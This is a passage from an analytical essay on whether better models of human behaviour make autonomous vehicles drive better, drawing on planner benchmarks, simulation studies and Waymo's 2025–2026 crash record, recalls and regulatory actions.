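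Waymo has since changed the system so that a sudden rise in such requests triggers an alert. It can also tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product manager Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

This should work well for dark traffic lights, because the same response is right at nearly every junction. It would not work for police officers directing traffic, since one officer may wave cars through while another stops them. The two problems can also occur together. During the same power cut, police had to direct traffic by hand, so a normally rare situation became common across part of the city in a single evening.

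### The freezing robot

Margins, forecasts that lose confidence and requests for help all make a car slow down or stop when things are unclear. Taken far enough, this produces what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) defines a robot as frozen when its collision-avoidance system finds that every possible velocity might lead to a collision. The robot then halts or moves back and forth indefinitely.

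A car can get stuck this way even with very few people around. Someone who might walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 4.5 metres of where they started after three seconds. That is a circle 9 metres across, wider than many streets. A car that refuses to enter any place where the person might be cannot pass, even if the person is standing on the pavement looking at a phone.

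A better human model would shrink the circle, but that may not be enough to prevent freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes freezing partly to overly cautious forecasts. But it also cites work arguing that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going, unless it has a model of how people and robots cooperate. In a dense crowd, the paths people intend to take may leave no gap, so the robot can get through only because people will step aside.

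Freezing can be dangerous as well as annoying, because whether a stop is safe depends on the place and on how other people will react to it. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, a policy slowed the car down inside an intersection, and the car was hit from behind. During the San Francisco power cut, stalled Waymo cars held up an ambulance and firefighters, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

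### Counting on other people

The usual reply is that a car doesn't have to plan for everything people might do, because most of them will try to avoid a collision too. Human drivers rely on this all the time. Consider a car joining a lane in which everyone is travelling at 20 metres per second. With the 40-metre safe distance used earlier, it needs a gap of 85 metres, made up of 40 in front, 40 behind and 5 for the car itself. If the drivers in the lane leave 40 metres between cars, no such gap will appear. A car that expected none of them to make room would wait until the traffic thinned.

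A human driver would usually indicate, start to move over and expect the driver behind to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the idea that a careful car must never make others change what they are doing, because such a car would block traffic.

*L2B* (2020) describes a robot that asks for cooperation more directly, learning when to address the pedestrians around it so that they clear a path. *Frozone* shows that a robot can freeze less often without assuming cooperation, but it was designed for moderately dense crowds, with up to one person per square metre.

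A car that relies on people's cooperation has to predict how they will respond to it, which is harder than predicting where they would go if it weren't there. It has to estimate whether the driver behind has seen it, whether that driver will make room, and how its own movement will affect both. It must also allow for pedestrians who have learned that driverless cars nearly always stop.

A coarse model may be good enough to predict most drivers. But if 99 in 100 drivers make room for a merging car, a robotaxi that merges 20 times a day will still meet one who doesn't about every five days, perhaps because the driver is distracted or angry. The car can often find out safely whether a driver will make room by moving over slowly and checking whether the gap opens. This requires it to infer what the driver intends early enough to give up the merge.

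## Does a more accurate model of people make a better driver?

The rival views disagree about whether a more accurate human model makes a car drive better, and whether the remaining failures have much to do with people. Only the record of cars on real roads can settle the second question. The first is easier to study, because researchers can change how well a simulated car forecasts people without changing the rest of its software.

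Cohen's hypothesis implies that more accurate models of people should do little to improve driving in ordinary traffic but help a great deal in rare interactions. The evidence supports the claim about ordinary traffic. The one about rare interactions is harder to test because a fair test needs simulated people who behave like real people in situations that hardly anyone has recorded.

### Crude forecasts, good scores

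In 2023, a planner with one of the crudest human models in use beat the leading learned planners on nuPlan, a benchmark that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, called it PDM-Closed. It is the planner that later came within two points of Gigaflow, and it works in five steps:

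1. It finds the centre line of the lanes along its route.
2. It forecasts that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
3. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model to draw up 15 plans, which combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
4. It simulates the first four seconds of each plan and scores the result for safety, progress and comfort.
5. It follows the best plan, or brakes hard if even that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds.

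On Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 when other cars reacted and 93 when they replayed their recorded movements. The best learned planner scored 72 and 73. The simple Intelligent Driver Model, then more than 20 years old, beat it with 77 and 76. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's benchmark paper, also puts the Intelligent Driver Model well ahead of a learned planner.

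Dauner and colleagues also measured how well each system predicted the recorded driver's path. The best predictor was a small network that received the centre line and the car's own recent movement, but nothing about other road users. It scored 86 for prediction but only about 50 for driving, because its small errors added up until it left the road. PDM-Closed scored 42 for prediction. Predicting what a human driver would do was therefore quite a different skill from driving well.

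A high score on Val14 is weak evidence, however, that a car can cope with real people. The reacting cars all follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. A tested car that repeats the human driver's recorded path scores only 80 among the reacting cars, presumably because those cars don't move as the original traffic did.

### The drop in rarer scenes

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) first looked for hard cases in Val14. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 scenes. Faults in the simulation, such as a car placed off the road at the start, explained 28 of these, and basic planning errors explained another 13. Only the other ten involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges.

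They therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 scenes made by adding parked vehicles, traffic cones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes to nuPlan recordings. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, but it still did better than the other existing planners they tested.

The breakdown suggests that this result doesn't support Cohen, although it appears to. PDM-Closed lost points mainly because it could not change lanes. It scored 0 at accident sites, 9 when it had to overtake through the oncoming lane, and 18 at roadworks. These three kinds of scene account for 59% of all the points it lost, while jaywalkers account for 11%.

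In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) raised PDM-Closed's interPlan score from 42 to 64 without a better forecast of other people, by adding plans for moving into other lanes along the route. Giving it 60 plans of the old kind instead of 15 raised the score only to 43, so the improvement came from the new manoeuvres.

By 2026 the best planners had little left to gain on Val14 but were still far from solving interPlan. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner. It rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds if everyone else kept a constant velocity, then picks the best remaining path. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses only a learned planner. The scores below are for traffic that reacts.

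| Planner | Approach | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (2023) | rules | 92 | 42 |
| PDM with added lane changes (2025) | rules | 92 | 64 |
| Mosaic (April 2026) | rules and learning | 94 | 54 |
| ExecDiffuser (October 2026) | learning | 87 | 38 |

Mosaic's two planners scored 41 and 44 on interPlan separately, so choosing between them added at least ten points. On Val14, each planner caused 25 collisions alone, and the combination caused 16. Choosing well is a separate problem from generating good paths. When Pei and colleagues improved the set of paths a planner could choose from, the best available path got better, but the path it chose got slightly worse.

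These results don't show that models of people are unimportant in rare interactions. Only ten of interPlan's scenes have jaywalkers, and its simulated drivers follow simple rules, although some are assertive and react only once the car being tested has fully entered their lane. A crude forecast may be good enough for interPlan because the people it simulates behave so simply.

### What a perfect forecast is worth

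Distelzweig and colleagues tested this more directly by running several planners on Val14 with no forecast of other road users, with their usual forecast, and with a perfect forecast taken from the recording. PDM-Closed scored 41 with no forecast, 93 with its usual constant-velocity forecast, and 94 with the perfect one. For this planner in ordinary traffic, a crude model of people therefore added 52 points, and a perfect forecast added only one more.

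Some learned planners did worse with perfect forecasts. The score of one, DTPP, fell from 65 to 54. In one scene, it avoided a pedestrian crossing at a junction when it used its own inaccurate forecast, but hit her when given the correct one. This is possibly because DTPP had learned to judge plans using its own imperfect forecasts, so accurate ones were unfamiliar. On interPlan, perfect forecasts lowered the scores of all four learned planners in the comparison.

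Such results could mean that forecasts matter little, or that planners use them badly. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pairing the same forecasts with two planners. Suppose a van in the next lane will probably stay there but might cut in. One planner plans only for the most likely future, in which the van stays. The other, a contingency planner, makes a plan for each possibility, and both plans must start with the same actions. The car can then keep enough room to brake until it is clear what the van will do.

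They ran both planners in 50 nuPlan scenes in which the car and another road user could reach the same spot at nearly the same time. Scores run from 0 to 1. The forecast error is the average distance between the real path and the forecast, or the closest of six forecasts where there were several.

| Source of forecasts | Forecast error | Single-future planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
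| Simple physics | 1.5–2.9 m | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 m | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The single-future planner gained nothing from learned forecasts. It drove worse with Autobot's, probably because they changed abruptly from one moment to the next. The contingency planner gained from every learned model, and the best provided about three-quarters of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring. But the planner didn't always drive better with a more accurate model. Wayformer had the smallest error, yet the planner drove better with MTR-Mini, a smaller version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters.

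*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) also found that standard accuracy scores differ substantially from driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues' evidence is limited, since one collision in 50 scenes changes the collision rate by two percentage points, and the other road users repeated recorded movements. Still, it suggests that a better model of people helps in busy traffic if the planner can prepare for more than one future. This is consistent with Baniodeh and colleagues' large experiment at Waymo, in which forecasting and driving improved together.

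### Realistic people as training partners

Models of people also serve as practice partners for policies that learn by trial and error. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, October 2026) tested on two tasks whether the most lifelike partner gives the best training.

Jiang and colleagues built eight models of the drivers surrounding a car on a simulated motorway. Three followed rules, including a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that could change lanes. Three were neural networks trained to copy drivers on German motorways, and two accelerated and swerved at random. The researchers trained a driving policy with each model, then tested every policy with versions of all eight, mostly fitted to separate recordings.

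In the other task, a robot had to take an object from a person's hand. Six models controlled the giver's hand. Two were based on rules and four were learned from recordings of people passing objects to each other. The robot earned rewards for getting closer to the hand and for reaching it.

The researchers then asked whether standard measures of likeness to human behaviour would have picked the best training partner. They scored each measure by its regret:

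regret = (best policy's reward − chosen policy's reward) / (best policy's reward − worst policy's reward)

If the best policy earns 30, the worst earns 10, and the measure picks a partner whose policy earns 25, the regret is (30 − 25)/(30 − 10), or 0.25. A regret of 0 means the measure picked the best partner, and 1 means it picked the worst.

| Measure of likeness | Motorway driving | Object handover |
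|---|---|---|
| Average difference in features such as speed | 0 | 1 |
| Fréchet distance (compares averages and spread) | 0 to 0.85 | 1 |
| Density (how closely simulated movements cluster around real ones) | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.07 |

The ranges arise because each measure requires a numerical summary of the movements, and its result changed with the choice of summary. No measure worked reliably on both tasks. Selecting a partner by the average difference in features gave the best partner for driving but the worst for handover.

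The best motorway partner by this test was a simple neural network that closely matched human speeds and gaps on average, but whose simulated drivers had a crash rate of 63%. Training a policy with the drivers it would later meet was not always best. In tests among drivers following the Intelligent Driver Model, the policy trained with that model scored lower than policies trained with five of the other models. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult partners teach a policy to cope with trouble, as long as their behaviour has some structure. The random drivers crashed even more and made poor partners.

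However, the overall ranking averages rewards over all eight kinds of test driver, including the two random ones, so the "best" policy was the one that did best in a mixture of traffic that no real road contains. None of the policies was tested with real people either. The result with the Intelligent Driver Model doesn't depend on that average, and is better evidence that a more realistic model of people isn't necessarily more useful for training.

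A lifelike policy isn't necessarily a good driver either. Distelzweig and colleagues (2026) found that in busy scenes SMART, the imitation model, moved more like people than a policy trained by self-play. But SMART scored 28 as a driver among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, while the self-play policy scored 45. Among very cautious simulated drivers, the scores were 10 and 40. SMART was ahead only in log replay, by a point. The scoring favours the self-play policy, because it requires the car to reach a destination, which the policy was rewarded for in training.

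### Beyond driving

The handover results suggest that the mismatch also occurs outside traffic. However, difficult partners had no clear advantage in that task, perhaps because the person and the robot have the same goal.

In Carroll and colleagues' soup-cooking game, by contrast, training with a model of human cooks clearly helped. The two findings are compatible because Carroll and colleagues compared a human model with no human model, while Jiang and colleagues compared human models with each other. The first comparison resembles going from no forecast to a constant-velocity forecast, which raised PDM-Closed's score by 52 points.

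The freezing robot problem illustrates another limit of accurate forecasts. A robot may be unable to get through a dense crowd even if it knows exactly where people intend to walk, because it also needs to know how they would respond if it moved. A car merging into dense traffic likewise needs to know how other drivers would respond.

### How often people do extreme things

Realism matters for testing even if realistic partners aren't always the best for training. A simulator can't show how often a car will crash unless the simulated people do dangerous things about as often as real people do.

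Most simulators fail this test, according to *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They often start from a driver's expected acceleration and add random variation from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which fits everyday driving well but makes extreme actions almost impossible.

Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation that expresses its uncertainty. They then measured how many of these standard deviations separated the real acceleration from the predicted one. Across recordings from the United States, Europe and China, the results closely followed a formula that they call a shifted power law:

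chance of a deviation larger than s = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

Here a is a positive number that sets the scale, and k is a negative number that controls how slowly the chance falls as s grows. With a at 5 and k at −0.21, the average for human drivers, the chance of a deviation larger than five is 2^(−4.76), or about one in 27. A bell curve gives one in 1.7 million. On average over the datasets, the bell curve underestimated the chance of such deviations by a factor of about 71,000, while the new formula slightly overestimated it.

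One in 27 is a suspiciously high rate, however. If the predicted standard deviations were right, at most one in 25 accelerations could lie that far from the prediction, whatever the shape of the distribution. Even a rate near that limit would require nearly all the other accelerations to match the prediction exactly, so the network's standard deviations are probably too small. A wider bell curve would remove much of the 71,000-fold gap but still fail for more extreme behaviour.

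Simulated crashes provide more convincing evidence, because Chen and colleagues did not fit the formula to crashes. They simulated motorway traffic in which each car reacted to up to eight neighbours and drew a new acceleration at every step. With the bell curve, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles (57 million kilometres), a distance over which real drivers would have about 70. With the shifted power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality, and the difference was not statistically significant. Simulated driverless cars had 1.3 crashes per million miles with the formula, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in reality.

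A simulator like this could make importance sampling more trustworthy, since that method depends on knowing how often dangerous events really happen. But the simulator can produce the right number of crashes from the wrong causes. A driver who looks at a phone for three seconds makes one long mistake, whereas the simulator makes 15 separate random draws in that time. The size of the random variation depends on the situation, but the network's inputs cover only the lanes, movements and spacing of vehicles, so they leave out a flooded lane or an officer's signal. The formula describes how sharply vehicles accelerate, but not what a person intends or means by a gesture.

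### Simulating what nobody has recorded

Chen and colleagues could extend a curve from common to rare behaviour because both consist of accelerations. Many rare interactions have no common version to extrapolate from. Millions of recordings of ordinary motorway driving, for example, are of very little help in predicting what a driver reversing up a slip road will do when a car appears behind them.

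A simulator can show how people behave in a rare event only if its designers already know, so using it to find out is circular. Suppose a designer assumes that 99% of reversing drivers stop when they notice the car and 1% keep reversing. A policy trained in this simulator learns that driving past is fairly safe, and a test in the same simulator appears to confirm this. If 10% of real drivers keep reversing, the real danger is ten times what the test measured. More simulated runs would only give a more precise estimate of the risk under the designer's assumption.

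Benchmarks for rare scenes have this problem too. Hallgarten and colleagues point out that recording an emergency stop for a child who runs into the road would be dangerous and unethical, so they scripted their jaywalkers. These pedestrians step out when the car approaches, in places such as bus stops where a careful driver might expect them. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes a newer set of 80 rare scenes, made by combining ten base scenes with eight templates. Such scenes can test whether a car copes with behaviour the designers thought of, but not whether real people behave that way.

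Self-play and simulated attackers don't require anyone to script each movement, and may produce behaviour that nobody expected. But they don't show how often real people behave that way, or how people would respond to the car.

### Data that could break the circle

The missing information has to come from real people. Large fleets are one source, since they regularly encounter rare events and record what the other person does next. If a fleet encountered 30 drivers reversing up slip roads and all of them stopped for the car, its operator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% keep going. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such encounters. Baidu's robotaxis have already driven far enough for this if the event happens once in a million kilometres, but not if it is much rarer. Companies could reach that number sooner by pooling their recordings.

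Fixed cameras at junctions could provide more recordings of encounters between human road users. Unlike dramatic clips posted online, they also capture the many occasions on which nothing went wrong, which are needed to work out how often a behaviour leads to danger. However, people may treat a driverless car differently from one with a driver, so these recordings can't replace data from encounters with driverless cars.

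Recordings also need to include different actions by the car. If a fleet always stops for a reversing driver, its data can't show what would happen if a car sounded its horn or pulled onto the shoulder instead. Small, safe variations would help, such as stopping slightly earlier or leaving more room. Volunteers could face more dangerous cases in a driving simulator or virtual reality, although people may take more risks when they know they can't be hurt.

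Hand signals are much easier to record safely than emergencies. Researchers could film many police officers and road workers directing ordinary traffic, or ask them to direct test cars on a closed road, and have them explain what each gesture meant. These recordings would be a large improvement on footage of one actor in front of a white wall, and would supply the kind of human knowledge that self-play is least able to discover.

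Researchers should keep some of the real encounters out of training and use them to test the simulated people. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge already does this for ordinary traffic. The same test could start just before a driver reverses or an officer raises a hand, and be run enough times to include unlikely outcomes. If real people often did things that almost never happened in the simulator, a car's good record there would be little reason to trust it on the road.

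## What driverless fleets get wrong on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 270 million miles (435 million kilometres) with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. But the same fleet has driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and in November 2026 one of its cars tried to overtake a police roadblock. If Cohen is right, most of the remaining failures should come from people behaving in unusual ways.

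### The crash record

Waymo uses the human crash rate in the areas it serves to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same mileage, then compares that estimate with its own crash count. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo (2025) provides data files so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. The latest figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reports the reductions both as percentages and as numbers of crashes, so readers can easily estimate how many crashes the percentages are based on.

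| Crashes that injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| a pedestrian | 94 | 7 | 93% |
| a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| a motorcyclist | 44 | 8 | 82% |

Seven crashes are too few to estimate the reduction for pedestrians precisely. The long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85%, which would still be excellent, to about 97%.

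Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest with pedestrians, which appears to count against Cohen's hypothesis. If people were the main obstacle to safe driving, we might expect the advantage to be smallest there. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the total for all injuries includes crashes in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo car, which better driving can hardly prevent. Human drivers also hit pedestrians partly because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car that is never impaired or distracted gets much of the advantage without understanding people.

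The driverless fleets' record is too short to compare deaths. Liu and Feng estimate that a comparison would take 300 million miles even with no deaths, and the fleets have driven slightly less than that.

In its own comparison over about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

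Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on human crashes are easy to get, while data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through. Analysts mentioned by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo also compared its figures to December 2025 with human crash rates for surface streets (roads other than freeways). A good result on that comparison is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where the worst failures of November 2026 took place.

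Waymo operated in 15 American cities that month (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and had 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), ten times as many as in late 2023. The company reportedly plans to have 20,000 (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). A fleet of that size would meet each kind of rare situation more than four times as often.

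Crash rates also leave out every failure that doesn't end in a crash, and those have caused most of Waymo's recent trouble with regulators.

### Three early collisions

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night in March 2018, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never registered that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, was looking at a phone.

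Herzberg was walking steadily. A constant-velocity forecast would have predicted the collision if the software had kept track of her.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had its worst failure in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car misclassified the collision and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. The first crash was rare human behaviour, but the car did its worst damage afterwards, because it had lost track of where she was. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

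Waymo's failures are better documented because an American company that recalls vehicles has to describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filing. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update, which the cars may receive before the filing appears.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the clearest case of a bad forecast. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were gentle and nobody was hurt.

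Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next is likely to as well, whereas two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake within minutes of each other. The filing doesn't describe the wrong prediction, but the software may have predicted that the pickup would go where its body or wheels were pointing. If so, assuming constant velocity would again have given the better forecast, because the pickup was following the truck.

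### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that Waymo's cars were failing to stop. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes the problem.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes stopped for school buses and then drove on too soon. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. This software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car forward to make room. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then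 continued while the stop arm was still out. Police had issued 12 citations for this by mid-November, when Waymo finished installing a fix in all 3,067 affected cars. There were no collisions.

This gives Cohen less support than it first seems to. A mistake about a bus driver's intentions led the car to break the law, but those intentions hardly matter here, because the stop arm means stop whether or not the bus is about to leave. The car ranked two considerations in the wrong order, and the fix put waiting for the bus first.

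The case also resembles that of DTPP, the planner that drove worse when given perfect forecasts. Changing how a system predicts people can worsen decisions that worked with the old predictions, even if the new ones are more accurate. Waymo didn't state in its filing whether its new predictions were more accurate. Stopped school buses aren't rare, so the rarity view doesn't easily explain the case either.

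On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools documented another six. In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

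Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this may partly reflect the longer period after it. The new behaviour began when Waymo deployed the software widely in mid-September 2025, about two months before the fix was complete. Roughly eight school months then passed before the new inquiry. Even if the fix had cut the monthly rate by 70%, more than half of the incidents would have come after it. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA has hidden the total count, and Waymo reports no citations since March.

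One later incident was quite different from those in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. Three human drivers passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth human driver passed while it waited for the answer. A staff member in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past with the bus's stop arms still out, and a fifth human driver followed.

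The policy recognised that it might have to stop and, because it was unsure, asked for help, as it was supposed to. It did better than all five human drivers until a sixth person gave it a wrong answer. Five drivers at one bus are not a representative sample, but they show that people also fail to stop for school buses. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the rates.

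### Dark traffic lights, a hidden child and flooded roads

Waymo's problems during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 were mainly organisational. Too many of its cars sent requests about dark traffic lights to remote staff at once, and a better model of human behaviour would not have shortened the queue of requests.

Emergency scenes can require a car to understand people better. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) links to an earlier story about a Waymo car that took its passenger into an apparent police standoff in Los Angeles. Such a scene may have no cones or signs, so a driver has to infer from the officers' actions that nobody should go that way. Too little is public about the Los Angeles case to say what the car got wrong.

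On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists one injury, and the NTSB is also investigating. No car can predict the path of a child it cannot see, but careful drivers slow down near a school before any child appears because they know children are likely to be around. The collision shows a failure to anticipate children only if the car was going too fast for the location, which investigators have not yet determined.

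Other failures have nothing to do with people. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that encountered an impassable flood on a 40 mph (64 km/h) road on 20 April 2026. Waymo changed its operations and recalled the fleet, but in November some of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco. Earlier recalls followed crashes into a utility pole and into gates and chains. The gate and chain recall, filed in May 2025, covered 1,212 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

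### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which a Waymo car entered a freeway construction zone. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May.

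Waymo attributes the May incidents to its software giving too much weight to other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which leaves open how many cars had each fault. Failing to recognise a row of cones as a closure is a problem with perception or with knowledge of roadworks, whereas a car that recognises the closure and enters anyway to avoid another hazard has ranked two considerations in the wrong order, as the cars at the school buses did.

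Waymo suspended freeway driving in May, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also made changes to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote staff do more to help a car that entered one anyway.

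Rivers reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. None of the 11 incidents led to a collision or an injury.

In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars drove 4 million miles a week. If each car in the larger autumn fleet drove as far, the 11 incidents happened over about 34 million miles, or one every 3 million miles. IIHS's figures imply that human drivers have about a dozen crashes in that distance. So a failure can be rarer than ordinary crashes and still alarm a regulator, especially when it puts road workers in front of a car at freeway speed. Only part of Waymo's driving was on freeways, so the rate per freeway mile was higher.

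The incidents also came in clusters, because cars with the same software met the same closure. The 13 entries in spring happened on only three days, so they may reflect three confusing closures rather than 13 independent mistakes.

### The police traffic break

The next day, 10 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre one or more California Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo car tried to pass and, according to Rivers, drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

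The failure at the traffic break fits Cohen's hypothesis better than any other documented failure. Traffic breaks are rare, and the right response depends entirely on what the officers want. A coarse model of human behaviour could predict the movements of the officers' vehicles fairly well, treating them as slow vehicles that drift from side to side. A planner using that forecast might reasonably look for a way round them, and comparing the forecast with how the vehicles actually moved would not reveal the error.

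The traffic break fits the general-reasoning view at least as well. Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but slowed down and stayed back, reasoning that a police officer who weaves about with flashing lights "probably isn't looking for a race". Hogan already knew what police officers do and why, so needed no examples.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV cited both the traffic break and the Burlingame closure, but based its finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" on the repeated entries into construction zones. ABC News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before they can return. By 17 November, when the order became public, Waymo had also stopped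 freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. It continued to serve surface streets and planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and it was still working on a permanent one on 30 November.

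### When the officer disappears from view

The other recall concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It is the closest thing in the public record to a test of how a driving policy responds to hand signals. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The defect was that a car might not stay stopped after an officer told it to stop. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

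So the car could recognise the gesture, but it apparently didn't account for the fact that an instruction to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the person who gave it. Human drivers take this for granted. If a policy bases each decision only on what is visible at that moment, nothing in it would make the car keep waiting. Gigaflow's policy, for example, has no memory. Waymo hasn't said whether its software had this weakness.

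If a car drives on once the officer who signalled it to wait is hidden from view, the error could be described as a failure to model people, because the officer still wants the car to wait. It could equally be a memory failure, which would also make the car lose track of a cyclist who had gone behind a van. The distinction affects the remedy, since better memory would help with both hidden officers and hidden cyclists, while more recordings of hand signals might help with neither.

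### Sorting the failures

Most of the incidents can be explained in more than one way. The table sorts them by what seems to have gone wrong and gives the most plausible alternative explanation.

| Incident | What went wrong | Alternative diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Uber pedestrian, 2018 | forecasting movement | the software failed to keep track of her |
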